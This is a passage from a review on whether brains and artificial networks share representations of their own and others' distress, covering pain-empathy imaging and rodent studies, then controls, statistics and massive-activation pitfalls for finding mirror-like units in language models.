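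*The Role of Cingulate Cortex in Vicarious Pain* (Yesudas and Lee, 2015) describes an experiment by Gu and Han in which people looked at pictures of hands in painful or neutral situations. When they attended to the pain, the painful pictures produced more activity in the mid-cingulate cortex. When they counted the hands instead, the difference was no longer significant. This effect of attention is weaker evidence for salience than it looks, because the responses in the parietal recordings of hand actions also depended on whether the observed action was relevant, yet they carried specific information about it.

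In another experiment that Yesudas and Lee describe, participants watched a needle prick the hands of people who supposedly felt no pain from it. Activity in the mid-cingulate cortex still increased. A signal that represents the agent-neutral concept "someone is in trouble" should not respond in this case, because nobody is in trouble. A salience detector should respond, because needles are alarming, and so should a system that protects the viewer's own hand.

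The objection does show that activity in these regions is not enough to infer pain. It does not show that all the cells there are salience detectors, because brain scans and the field potentials that Liberati and colleagues recorded both pool many neurons. In the mouse cingulate cortex, for example, some neurons respond to pain and others to itch. In *Distinct calcium responses distinguish itch- and pain-associated neurons*, Lee and Ko (2026) trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using their activity over time. It did almost as well after they rescaled each neuron's activity, so the groups do not differ only in how strongly they respond. Pain and itch are both unpleasant and hard to ignore, so if these neurons signaled only salience, there would be little reason to expect different cells to respond to each.

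### Patterns that carry over from self to other

Pattern analysis examines activity at a finer scale than whole regions. A scan divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and a classifier learns which pattern across voxels distinguishes two conditions, such as pain and no pain. Researchers can cross-decode by training the classifier on people's own pain and testing it on their responses to someone else's, or the reverse.

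*Felt and Seen Pain Evoke the Same Local Patterns of Cortical Activity* (Corradi Dell’Acqua, Hofstetter and Vuilleumier, 2011) gave early support for a shared code by finding similar local patterns for felt and seen pain in the insula and the mid-cingulate cortex. But in the anterior insula, the pattern for a person's own pain also appeared when the person perceived negative but painless stimuli, which is the main weakness of the shared-code interpretation.

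Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues followed this up in 2016 with a better control. They scanned 19 women while they received painful shocks or disgusting tastes, calibrated to be equally unpleasant, or saw a friend receive them. The women also played a game in which strangers made unfair offers of money to them or their friend. The researchers measured classification with d′, which is zero when classification is at chance.

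In the left anterior insula and the mid-cingulate cortex, a classifier for a woman's own pain could also detect her own disgust (d′ of at least 0.30) and her friend's pain (at least 0.21). It detected her friend's disgust at least as well. This suggests that the shared code is closer to general unpleasantness than to pain specifically. The effects were small, since an unbiased classifier with a d′ of 0.30 is right about 56% of the time. Activity in the right anterior insula distinguished each unpleasant event from its neutral control, but classifiers there mostly did not transfer between kinds of event or between self and other.

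Matching the events for unpleasantness did not separate unpleasantness from arousal. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues point out that pleasant events can also be arousing and salient, and that their experiment included no such events.

Krishnan and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a pattern represents pain only if it follows how much pain people report, does not respond to painless events, and works for several types of pain. They applied heat of 46 to 48°C to the forearms and feet of 28 people, who also looked at pictures of injured hands and feet while imagining that the injuries were their own. On average, the participants rated the heat and the pictures as about equally intense.

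The "neurologic pain signature", a brain-wide pattern from earlier research, identified the more painful of two conditions in every participant for heat, but in only 32% for the pictures, where guessing would give 50%. A new pattern trained on the pictures was 100% accurate for pictures and 64% accurate for heat, which was not significantly better than guessing. Neither pattern can be a general salience signal, because such a signal should have increased with both the heat and the pictures.

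The experiment also tested whether the brain encodes the location of pain in the same way for self and other. Classifiers could distinguish an arm or hand from a leg or foot with 93% accuracy for both felt and seen pain. They relied on areas that map the body, such as the somatosensory cortex, for felt pain, but on other areas for seen pain, including the medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in thinking about other people's minds. This counts against the idea that seeing an injured foot re-creates the sensation of having one.

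Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, showed a much larger sample of 238 people pictures of injured limbs and of faces in pain. Given one painful and one harmless picture, the pattern for limbs identified the painful one 96% of the time and the pattern for faces 88%. When the researchers swapped the patterns, accuracy fell to 69% for faces and 78% for limbs, so the patterns were partly shared and partly specific to the cue. *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity* reports a similar mixture in the insulas of seven patients. At some sites activity followed the intensity of a woman's pain only when her face showed it, at others only when a belt slapped her hand, and at others in both cases.

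Zhou and colleagues also had the best control for arousal. Their participants viewed negative pictures that showed no pain. A separate group rated these pictures 6.3 out of 9 for arousal, compared with 5.8 for the injured limbs and 5.0 for the faces. The patterns for others' pain did not respond to these pictures, but they predicted how much pain people in a separate dataset felt from heat. Zhou and colleagues then built a general pattern for others' pain that also predicted felt pain but not arousal, and traced the shared information mainly to the middle of the insula.

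### Why the imaging studies disagree

Researchers disagree partly about what counts as shared. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues found a common code for unpleasantness, which is enough under a broad definition. Krishnan and colleagues do not count it because it also responds to disgust and unfairness, and they read the earlier pattern studies as broadly supporting their view that the shared response is not specific to pain.

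How researchers train a classifier also affects what it can find. Suppose one voxel's activity rises by 10 when I am in pain and not at all when you are, while another's rises by 1 in both cases. A classifier trained on my pain will do well using the first voxel alone, and will miss your pain. One trained on your pain has to use the second voxel, so it will detect mine too. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not be the most sensitive to shared representations, and that researchers looking for those should train on both kinds of pain at once. This effect of training cannot explain their whole result, though, because their pattern for seen pain also failed on felt pain.

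The tests within the overlapping regions are less decisive than the brain-wide ones. Patterns for felt and seen pain did not transfer in the anterior insula or the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex. But in the cingulate region, a classifier trained on seen pain could not reliably detect even seen pain (57% accuracy), so its failure to detect felt pain is weak evidence against a shared pattern. The insula classifier detected seen pain with 71% accuracy, which makes the failed transfer there more informative.

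The conflict with Zhou and colleagues is harder to explain, since both groups trained brain-wide patterns on pictures of injuries and tested them on heat. The results may differ because Krishnan and colleagues trained theirs to grade the intensity of injuries, while Zhou and colleagues trained theirs to tell painful pictures from harmless ones. Noticing that someone is hurt may share information with felt pain even if judging how badly they are hurt does not. Zhou and colleagues' larger sample may also have revealed an effect too weak for the smaller study to detect.

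Heat and photographs reach the brain through different senses, which makes a common pattern harder to find. Li, Racey and colleagues (2025), in *Individual differences in vicarious pain as a shift in the self–other boundary*, avoided this problem by using identical displays for shocks to the participant and supposed shocks to the experimenter. An arrow showed who would receive the shock, and one, two or three lightning bolts stood for no, low or high pain. A classifier trained on the experimenter's pain detected the participant's own pain above chance in all eight regions they examined, even though it could not detect the experimenter's pain in any of them. This may be because the participant's own pain produced a stronger signal, which even a weakly trained classifier can sometimes detect. But pain always came with more bolts than no pain, for both self and other, so the classifier may have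 detected a response to the bolts.

Li and colleagues were mainly interested in differences between people. As many as a quarter of people say they feel pain themselves when they see someone hurt. Among the 65 people in the study, classifiers were worse at distinguishing self trials from other trials in those who reported such feelings. In the left somatosensory cortex, classifiers trained on the experimenter's pain also worked better on the participant's own pain in this group. If a shared code is strong in a minority and weak in everyone else, a study of 20 or 30 people could easily find it or miss it depending on who took part.

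### Placebos as a causal test

All these studies look for similar activity. A placebo lets researchers change people's response to their own pain and see whether their response to other people's pain changes too. Rütgen and colleagues (2015) gave people an inactive treatment that the recipients believed was a painkiller. Such placebos reduce the response to both kinds of pain. Li and colleagues add that drugs that block opioid receptors, through which the body's natural painkillers work, affect the brain's response to both.

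A belief about one's own pain would be unlikely to change the response to someone else's if the two kinds of pain depended on entirely separate processes. The placebo result therefore favors a common process over overlap within a region. It is weaker evidence about what that process represents, because a person who expects relief may become calmer in general, and opioids affect more than pain. Showing that the common process is specific to pain would require that the placebo leave responses to equally unpleasant but painless events unchanged.

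Studies of brain damage also test causation, and they give less support to the idea that empathy depends on the shared regions. Yesudas and Lee cite lesion studies indicating that the anterior and mid-cingulate cortex are not essential for empathy. People may recognize and respond to others' pain in several ways, only some of which involve their own pain system.

### Single neurons in rats

Brain scans and placebo experiments can't show whether the same cells respond to a person's own pain and to someone else's. There is very little evidence from human neurons. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* mentions recordings from the anterior cingulate cortex of patients, in which heat activated pain-related cells both when the patient felt it and when the patient saw someone else receive it. Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat’s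 Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, count only one such neuron, and they set out to find more in rats.

The researchers implanted electrodes in 17 rats that had previously received footshocks paired with a tone. Each rat then watched another rat receive shocks, felt a painful heat laser on its own paws or tail, and heard the tone again. The tone controlled for salience because it frightened the rats without hurting them. In other control trials, the shock went to a grid beside the other rat, or the laser was aimed close to the recorded rat without touching it.

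The researchers could follow 84 cells through all three sessions, and 59 of these responded to the other rat's shocks. Of the 59, 28 also responded to the rat's own pain and 14 to the tone, but only three responded to both its own pain and the tone. If those two responses were unrelated, six or seven of the 59 cells would have responded to both. If the cells were detecting salience, the number would have been even higher. In 23 of the 28 cells that responded to both rats' pain, the laser produced significantly more activity than the tone did.

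This is the best single-cell evidence against a simple salience explanation, but the tone was not an ideal match for the laser. The tone signaled pain to come, while the laser caused pain immediately. The researchers also played the tone a day later, when some cells could have drifted away from the electrodes. Carrillo and colleagues did find that another group of rats froze about as much at the tone as at the sight of the shocks, which suggests that the two were similarly distressing. However, they do not rule out that arousal or salience explains why cells responded to one and not the other.

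The count of 28 mirror neurons is less impressive than it seems, for the reason Csibra gave about grasping. Carrillo and colleagues compared it with the number expected from false positives alone, at 5% per test. But the published counts imply that 20 to 30 cells would have responded to both the laser and the other rat's shocks even if the two responses were unrelated. The exact number depends on how many of the remaining cells responded to the laser.

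Cross-decoding gives better evidence of a common code. A decoder trained to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the activity of 69 cells could also estimate the strength of the laser, with a correlation of 0.66 between actual and decoded intensity. When the decoder was trained on the laser and tested on the shock, the correlation was only 0.13. This asymmetry would be expected if the clearest signals of a rat's own pain came from cells that don't respond to other rats. When Carrillo and colleagues used only the 11 cells that responded to both kinds of pain, decoding worked in both directions. This is a weak test because they had selected cells whose activity increased in both conditions, which makes transfer likely whatever the cells encode. Cells that track arousal would also allow transfer in either test, since stronger shocks and stronger heat are both more arousing.

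The sounds also differed. The cells responded most when the shocked rat squeaked and jumped, and stronger shocks caused louder squeaks, up to about 87 decibels. The laser did not make the recorded rat squeak this way, so the cells were not simply responding to squeaks in both cases. They must connect two physically different events. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that rats learn this connection during their own earlier shocks, when they feel pain and hear themselves squeak at the same time. Heyes gives a similar account of how mirror neurons for actions develop.

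The researchers then injected the anterior cingulate cortex of six new rats with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and that of eight others with salt water. The muscimol rats froze much less when they saw another rat receive shocks, but froze as much as the others when they heard the tone. The area therefore contributes to the response to another's distress, and the drug did not simply make the rats fearless or unable to freeze. However, muscimol silences every neuron in the area, not just the mirror neurons. The experiment also did not test the rats' response to their own pain, which should also weaken if the drug silences a shared representation.

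*Vicarious Emotions of Fear and Pain in Rodents* argues against the idea that observers merely copy the other animal's behavior without sharing its emotion. Observers do not copy the jumps of a shocked rat, and although they freeze more when their partner freezes more, the two do not freeze at the same moments. This fits an emotion that spreads slowly from one animal to the other better than it fits mimicry.

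Looking only for cells that become more active in both conditions can also miss cells whose activity changes in opposite directions for self and other. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Affective mirror and anti-mirror neurons relate to prosocial help in rats*, call these anti-mirror neurons, a different use of the term from Hickok's, and connect both them and mirror neurons to helping. The 11 human cells that fired more when the patient acted and less when the patient watched show the same opposite pattern.

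### Arousal in the observer and the sufferer

Caldarelli, Zucca and colleagues (2026), in *Pupillometry and brain-wide c-Fos mapping uncover multimodal mirror emotional contagion related networks*, measured the pupils of mice, which widen with arousal. When one mouse received a tail shock, its pupils dilated, and so did those of a mouse beside it. Stronger shocks caused more dilation in both. The observer did not move more than usual, so a researcher watching only its behavior could have missed the change. Any neuron that tracks arousal could therefore look like a mirror neuron for pain, even in an observer that appears calm.

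Caldarelli and colleagues considered whether the observer was just reacting to the shocked mouse's sudden movement. For each mouse, they estimated a response threshold, the shock strength at which its response reached half its maximum. Across 32 pairs, the observer's pupil threshold correlated with the shocked mouse's pupil threshold (0.39) but not significantly with its movement threshold (0.13). They take this as evidence that the observer responds more to distress than to movement. With so few pairs, though, the difference between the two correlations is too small to show that one relationship is stronger.

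Mice watched a video of a shocked mouse that was shown upright, upside down, or scrambled. The scrambled version kept the original's brightness, contrast and motion but no longer looked like a mouse. The observers' pupils dilated most for the upright video and least for the scrambled one, so they were aroused partly because they recognized what they saw. This makes shared content harder to separate from arousal. If recognizing distress causes arousal, an analysis that removes everything related to arousal may also remove some of the recognition.

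Overlap between brain regions is limited evidence for shared coding, as the brain-wide results from the same study show. Caldarelli and colleagues stained for c-Fos, a protein that neurons produce after they have been active. They found increases in 44 regions in shocked mice, and in the same 44 regions plus 44 others in observers. But the comparison animals neither received nor saw any shocks, so the shared increases could reflect arousal alone. The staining also cannot show whether the same cells respond to both experiences, because each mouse was tested in only one role.

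*Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* has a similar gap. It reports that a group of amygdala neurons responded more strongly and for longer to a cagemate in pain than to an unharmed one. This comparison rules out a response to company in general, but a cagemate that was excited without being in pain would have been a stricter control.

There is good evidence that cells in the cingulate cortex can represent something specific about another animal. Mou and Ji (2025), in *Observational activation of anterior cingulate cortical neurons coordinates hippocampal replay*, studied rats that learned by watching another rat run through a maze. Neurons associated with particular paths during a rat's own runs became active again when it watched the other rat run the same maze. Arousal from watching may contribute to this activity, but it would not explain why the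 activity was specific to a path. The study does not show whether the region represents another animal's suffering as specifically, since a path through a maze is neither good nor bad.

Painless but upsetting events have been the most informative controls so far. They showed that much of the overlap in the human insula reflects general unpleasantness, and they are the reason to take the narrower pattern of Zhou and colleagues seriously. Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on single neurons for both self and other. Itch would be a good control because the mouse cingulate cortex distinguishes it from pain. Researchers could record the same cells while a mouse is in pain, while it itches, and while it watches another mouse in each state, then compare trials with equal pupil dilation. They could also add an equally arousing pleasant event. If cells that distinguish the mouse's own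 pain from its own itch also distinguished pain from itch in the other mouse, arousal would be a poor explanation.

Even then, the cells might represent the observer's own danger, since a shock to a neighbor is a warning. Carrillo and colleagues propose testing this by making the setting seem safer, which should weaken a signal of personal risk but not a signal of the other animal's distress. Their recordings hint that the cells signal the other animal's distress. The recorded rats had two extra weeks of habituation and were tested in a different setting from the one where they had been shocked. They froze unusually little, yet their cingulate neurons still responded strongly to the other rat's pain.

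## Stimulus and statistical controls for magnitude, arousal and novelty

Controls that separate shared coding from other explanations are easy to build in a toy game but harder to build in a language model, because few people can afford to retrain one. A weak control can lead researchers to mistake a salience detector for a shared representation, and a badly chosen one can hide a real shared representation.

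### Control events for each rival reading

Wyrick's game gives distress the largest code, so the direct test for magnitude is to give distress the smallest code and retrain the network. A unit that follows magnitude should then respond to hopping instead. Another option is one-hot coding, which gives each state of a square its own input, equal to 1 when the square is in that state and 0 otherwise, so that no state has a larger code than any other.

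Unit 3 in a retrained network doesn't correspond to unit 3 in the old one, so researchers have to compare whole networks, for example by counting how many units pass a test in ten training runs with each code. If the one-hot code has a single input for "a character in distress on this square", that input is already agent-neutral, and the network can get a shared representation from it without learning one. Separate inputs for Frog's distress and Toad's give a stricter test, since any overlap must then come from training. With either code, the network may still learn large weights for distress because distress matters to the task.

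An experimenter can match the norms of a trained language model's activations (the square root of the sum of their squares), though not recode its inputs. If control sentences and distress sentences produce equal norms in the layer that feeds a unit, overall input size cannot explain why the unit responds more strongly to distress. This control is imperfect because a unit's input also depends on how the activations line up with its weights.

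The controls for arousal are equally intense good events, such as a lottery win for the speaker or for her neighbor, and threats that endanger nobody, such as a flood in an empty valley. Their weakness is that intensity is hard to match. Zhou and colleagues relied on human ratings of arousal, which may be a poor guide to what is intense for a network. In Wyrick's game, the closest thing to a triumph is catching a fly, which restores up to four units of energy. This is mild compared with being stranded, so a unit that tracks arousal might not respond to it and would then pass the test. The control can also be too strict, since a unit that responds to both disasters and triumphs may represent "something important happened to someone", which is more specific than arousal.

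The control for novelty is a neutral event that was as rare in training as distress. A network without memory, like Wyrick's, cannot compare an event with what came just before, so an event can be novel to it only by being rare in training. The experimenter can also retrain the network with calm and distress equally common. Wyrick's setup suits this because a function labels the best action for each game state separately, so changing how often a state occurs doesn't change its label. It does change how much of the network's capacity goes to distress, so a third run with distress even rarer is worthwhile. If the response reflects novelty, it should grow in that run. In a language model, one can match sentences by the probability the model assigns to their words. But an improbable sentence need not describe an improbable event, and some events, such as house fires, are more common in stories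 than in life.

An experimenter can rule out a shared response by making self-distress and other-distress call for different actions. The game already does this to some extent, since a stranded Frog can only jump for flies while a stranded Toad needs help. The training data could also be relabeled so that leaping is never the right response to distress. If L2N0 is a signal to leap, no similar unit should respond to distress in a network trained on the relabeled data. This control is strict, because training is less likely to produce a shared representation for two situations that require different actions. A negative result would therefore not show that the original unit failed to represent distress.

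The table shows whether a unit should respond to each control under each reading, assuming that the experimenter has held everything else constant.

| Control | Shared distress | Magnitude | Arousal | Novelty | Shared response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distress with the smallest code, after retraining | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Intense good event | no | no | yes | no | no |
| Threat with nobody in danger | no | no | yes | no | only if it calls for the same action |
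| Rare neutral event | no | no | weakly, if surprise is arousing | yes | no |
| Distress as common as calm, after retraining | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Distress that calls for a different action | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter records the average activations of a network's four units in six conditions. All the numbers are invented. In the "large harmless number" condition, a common event has a code of 10 and affects nobody. The rare neutral event has a small code, and the intense good event is fairly rare and has a code of 8.

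| Unit | Calm | Self in distress | Other in distress | Large harmless number | Rare neutral event | Intense good event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared distress | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Magnitude | 4 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| Novelty | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Mixed | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The CMNI uses the smaller increase over calm, which is 9 − 4 = 5 for the magnitude unit and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 for the shared distress unit. The average over the four units is 1.975, and the magnitude unit contributes 63% of it.

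Standardizing puts the units on a common scale by dividing each increase by the standard deviation of that unit's six averages: 0.325 for shared distress, 2.43 for magnitude, 0.943 for novelty and 0.383 for mixed. A second correction subtracts the increase for whichever control event activates the unit most. Calm then cancels out, which leaves

controlled score = [min(self, other) − max(calm, controls)] / standard deviation

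Calm stays in the list of controls so that a unit gets no credit for control events that lower its activation.

| Unit | Minimum of increases | Standardized only | Standardized, minus strongest control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 5.0 | 2.06 | −0.41 |
| Novelty | 1.5 | 1.59 | −1.06 |
| Mixed | 0.8 | 2.09 | 1.04 |
| Shared distress | 0.6 | 1.84 | 1.54 |

The shared distress unit moves from last place to first. Standardizing alone would not have achieved this, since it leaves all four units between 1.6 and 2.1, with the magnitude unit still ahead of the shared distress unit. The subtraction makes the magnitude and novelty scores negative. Standardizing is still necessary for averaging over units, but if a unit is almost always inactive, its tiny standard deviation can turn a trivial response into a huge score.

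The mixed unit also passes. If it had not responded to any of the three control events, its score would have been 1.87, the highest of the four. Salience controls cannot detect mixed coding because that requires a test of congruence.

Noise also biases the controlled score downward, because the largest of several noisy control averages tends to be too high. With three equally effective controls, it exceeds the true value by about 0.85 standard errors on average, and with ten by about 1.5. Adding controls therefore lowers every unit's score slightly, even if the new controls do nothing. One remedy is to identify the strongest control in half of the data and measure the response to it in the other half.

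### The minimum as a statistical test

Brain-imaging researchers often want to know whether a voxel responds to both task A and task B, and popular software tested this with the smaller of the two test statistics. Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005), in *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, pointed out that the software used the wrong null hypothesis, which was that neither task had an effect. A significant result therefore meant only that at least one task had an effect. To conclude that both did, researchers must reject the hypothesis that at least one effect is absent.

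Suppose a unit's increase has a p-value of 0.001 for self-distress and 0.15 for other-distress. If neither effect exists and the tests are independent, the chance that both p-values are 0.15 or lower is 0.15² = 0.0225, so the unit would be significant under the old test. The correct p-value is the larger of the two, 0.15. At the 5% level, a unit passes the old test if both p-values are below about 0.22, so a unit that responds strongly to its own agent's distress and not at all to the other's would pass about 22% of the time.

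Under Nichols and colleagues' rule, each increase must be significant on its own, but the two comparisons need not be independent. This matters for the CMNI because it subtracts the same calm average from both conditions, so an error in that average shifts both increases in the same direction.

Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005), in *Conjunction revisited*, accepted that the rule was valid but called it very conservative. They argued that researchers rarely need to show every effect, only more effects than the number of comparisons that share an uninteresting one. This more lenient rule doesn't help much here, because a mirror claim requires both effects. Two comparisons with calm could never satisfy it anyway, since both kinds of distress are arousing and the rule would therefore require more than two effects.

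Requiring several controls does reduce statistical power. A proper test of shared distress would require a unit to respond more to both self and other distress than to each of three controls, which makes six comparisons. If the comparisons are independent and each has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, a genuine shared unit passes all six only 26% of the time. Researchers therefore need many examples of each event, which are easier to collect for artificial networks than for brains.

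### How many units chance would produce

If a unit's averages for calm, self-distress and other-distress differ only by noise of equal size, calm will be the lowest of the three a third of the time, giving the unit a positive minimum. Five of the 17 units in the first layer of Wyrick's network have a positive minimum, and noise alone would produce between five and six, so the count is no evidence of mirroring. However, the increases in L1N3 and the three other mirror candidates (L1N7, L1N12 and L1N13) are too large to be sampling noise if each average covers even a few hundred game states.

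With many thousands of game states, nearly any difference becomes statistically significant, so an untrained network with random weights is a useful baseline. If Frog's distress and Toad's distress reach a unit through different inputs, both weights will be positive in about a quarter of units. If the two characters occupy the same squares equally often, and both have a larger input code when in distress, the same weights largely determine both increases, so the share of units that respond to both could approach a half. The share in a trained network has to exceed the untrained baseline, preferably over several random starting points. This comparison controls only for the architecture and the input code, because an untrained network hasn't learned what is rare or important.

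Shuffling labels tests only whether a unit's score is higher than chance. Researchers randomly reassign the labels "calm", "self-distress" and "other-distress" to the inputs and recompute the score many times to see how high it gets by luck. Any salience detector will easily beat this baseline, because shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and salience. A more demanding version swaps labels only between distress and equally intense control events, so a unit beats the baseline only if it distinguishes the two.

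Random units can also serve as a baseline if they resemble the candidates. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses 12 random neurons matched by layer for comparison, and in one study also uses highly active neurons with little estimated effect on the output. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) shuffles neurons between groups while preserving group sizes and how often each neuron appears, and treats "always on" neurons separately. Neurons that are active on nearly every input are easily mistaken for mirror units.

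The most informative baseline for overlap between self and other may be overlap with a control event. Suppose that in an invented network of 10,000 units, 2,000 respond to self-distress, 2,000 to other-distress and 2,000 to a rare neutral event. If the responses were independent, any two of these groups would share about 400 units. If self-distress shares 850 units with the neutral event, an overlap of 900 with other-distress is only 50 units above the control, even though it is more than twice the number expected by chance.

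### Choosing units on one data set and scoring them on another

A researcher who picks the ten units with the highest scores and then reports their average score will exaggerate the effect, because some of the ten scored high by chance. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call this "double dipping". They examined all 134 functional MRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008, and found at least one such analysis in 42% of them. Another 14% did not give enough detail to tell.

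To show how much selecting voxels with the test data can inflate accuracy, the researchers selected voxels that distinguished between experimental conditions in the whole data set, then divided the data to train and test a classifier. The classifier appeared to decode both what people were looking at and what task they were doing with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure gave equivalent results on random numbers. When the researchers selected voxels using only the training data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real data, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for what people saw fell to about 75% but remained significant.

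Their other example is closer to comparing self and other. They simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not to D, selected voxels by how much more they responded to A than to D, and then compared A with B in the same data. The region falsely appeared to respond more to A than to B in 20 of 100 simulations, when a correct test would have given about five. In the same way, units selected by their response to self-distress will tend to show a weaker response to other-distress, even if the true responses are equal. Selecting units by the minimum of the two responses will instead make those responses look more alike than they are.

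The remedy is to choose units on one set of events and score them on another. For a language model, the two sets should describe different events. If "my house burned down" is in the first set and "my home burned down" is in the second, a unit that responds to fires will score well on both. When researchers compare many networks, as Wyrick did with over 3,500 saved checkpoints, they should use the first set to choose the network as well.

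### Very large activations in language models

Language models contain a few activations so large that they can dominate any score based on size. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) first described them as a general phenomenon in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value in the residual stream was 2,622, while the median was about 0.2. The massive values always appeared in the same two channels (fixed positions in the stream's list of numbers), and only on the first token (a word or piece of a word) and the first period or line break. Across 100 texts, the largest value averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, so it barely depended on what the text was about.

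The model depends on these values but does not use them to carry information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set four of them to zero, the model's average accuracy on a set of tests fell from 69% to 37%. When they set the same four to their average values instead, accuracy did not change.

Suppose someone applies the CMNI's formula to the residual stream, averaging each channel over all the tokens in a sentence. The calm sentences have 12 tokens, the distress sentences have 11, and none contains a period. In a channel where the first token's activation is 2,557, that token alone adds 2,557/12 ≈ 213 to the average for a calm sentence and 2,557/11 ≈ 232 to the average for a distress sentence. The channel's average therefore rises by about 19 for both self- and other-distress, roughly a hundred times the size of a typical activation. The channel would look like an extraordinary mirror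 unit only because the distress sentences are one token shorter.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain how these values arise in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, so the first layers transform it the same way whatever follows. This moves it toward a direction that one or two early layers amplify enormously. The result stays in the residual stream until layers near the end cancel it by adding values of opposite sign. In seven models, over 98% of the vocabulary triggered massive activations when placed first. A finished model depends on these activations, but a model trained differently does not have to. Training with an added normalization step cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 with no loss in predicting text.

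Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this explanation because it relies on an approximation that held for only one of the six models they examined. They found instead that a single channel in the input to the amplifying layer acts as a trigger. When they fed random, meaningless tokens into LLaMA-3.2-1B, this channel had a value of 8.8 for the first token in the example they show, while every other channel was below 2 in size. Putting a large value into that channel produced massive activations, but putting it into other channels did not. Nearly all of the effect passes through one unit in the layer, so it could also distort an index computed from units. Both accounts of the mechanism imply that the activations have little to do with meaning.

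*Embracing Anisotropy* (2026), by contrast, treats massive activations as interpretable, links some dimensions to subject areas and uses them to steer models. However, it excludes special tokens from its analysis and steers 100 to 500 dimensions at a time, far more than the handful that Sun and colleagues described. A channel might well carry information about the subject area on ordinary words and still have a huge, meaningless value on the first token.

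The first token is a particular hazard for research on self and other because many test sentences begin with "I" or "She". Normalization turns tokens with massive activations into nearly identical vectors. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between these vectors, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, was close to 1. A researcher who compares the two pronouns at the start of a text could find almost perfect self-other overlap in a model that represents the two people quite differently. If a model automatically adds a start marker before the text, the marker usually has the massive activation instead, but the first period may also have one.

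Leaving out the first token and punctuation removes much of the problem. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few dimensions dominate cosine similarity in language models, and recommended subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Researchers should also check which token position they read from. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that one dimension holds 32% of the variance in Llama-3.1's residual stream, but that the problem is absent at the token where the model's response becomes fixed.

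Ranking ordinary units by raw increase in activation causes a milder distortion, because it favors units in later layers. *Query-Adaptive Neuron Steering for LLMs* (2026) found that average activation rises with depth in much the same way whatever the text is about. It is therefore better to compare units within a layer.

### An audit of 17 language models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested how much such choices matter. They checked four reported parallels between language models and brains in 17 models from five families, with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They selected units and settings on one part of the data and scored them on another, expressed intervention strength relative to the norm of the residual stream, and compared results with random directions, shuffled labels and made-up concepts.

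Their result on single units is the most relevant to mirror claims. In one representative model, the most selective units distinguished a concept such as Paris from others with a d′ of about 6 on the data used to choose the units, but only about 2 on new data. For several concepts, the units did worse than those for the made-up concepts. Forcing one of these units to a high value also degraded the model's text without making it talk about the concept.

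How researchers choose units can determine which kinds they find. When Wu and colleagues ranked units by their linear correlation with a number in the prompt, the activity of every unit they found rose or fell steadily as the number increased. When they used a method that allowed for curves, they found in every model units whose activity peaked at a middle number, as that of number neurons in brains does. The CMNI similarly misses units that represent distress by becoming less active.

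They also disabled units that seemed specific to Chinese or English. When they chose units by estimated effect on the model's predictions, disabling the Chinese units impaired Chinese significantly more than English in all 17 models, but disabling the English units impaired English significantly more than Chinese in only five. They repeated the test in nine models with units chosen by their activity in each language, and each effect was significant in seven. The CMNI also ranks units by activity, so a high score is a poor guide to which units matter for behavior.

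In the headline steering result, larger models seemed easier to steer toward a concept when strength was fixed in raw units. But the same raw strength changed the residual stream by 12% to 27% of its norm, depending on the model. With comparable strengths and settings chosen on separate data, steering still worked at every size, but the trend with size was no longer significant. The estimated increase was 0.31 per doubling of model size (95% interval −0.11 to 0.73), so a moderate trend remains possible.

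Only one parallel, a map of the world, held up in all 17 models. In each, a probe could estimate the latitude and longitude of cities. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the absence of any intervention or selection of single units, and suggest that strict controls make no difference to pure decoding. That seems to trust probes too much, because a probe for distress that had learned to detect arousal would also beat shuffled labels easily, as the map did.

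One of the audit's tests would adapt well to comparing self with other, though the audit did not use it that way. Wu and colleagues checked whether units that responded most strongly to a certain number responded alike to "17" and "seventeen". In three model families, the correlation between the two response curves averaged 0.59 to 0.70, compared with 0.30 to 0.51 for random units in the same models. For distress, one could record a unit's responses to 40 good, bad and neutral events, first when they happen to the speaker and then when they happen to someone else. If the unit has shared coding, the order of the events by response strength should be similar in both cases, and more similar than it is for random units from the same layer. The order would also be similar for a salience detector, so the events would have to include pairs that match in intensity and rarity but differ in whether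 anyone is in trouble.

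## Probes and the baselines they need

A probe reads many units at once, so it can detect a representation of distress that no single unit carries, but it can also detect anything else that happens to separate the training examples. Testing the probe on other people's distress rules out some of these alternatives, but a probe that detects arousal can still pass this test because other people's distress is arousing too.

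### Cross-decoding step by step

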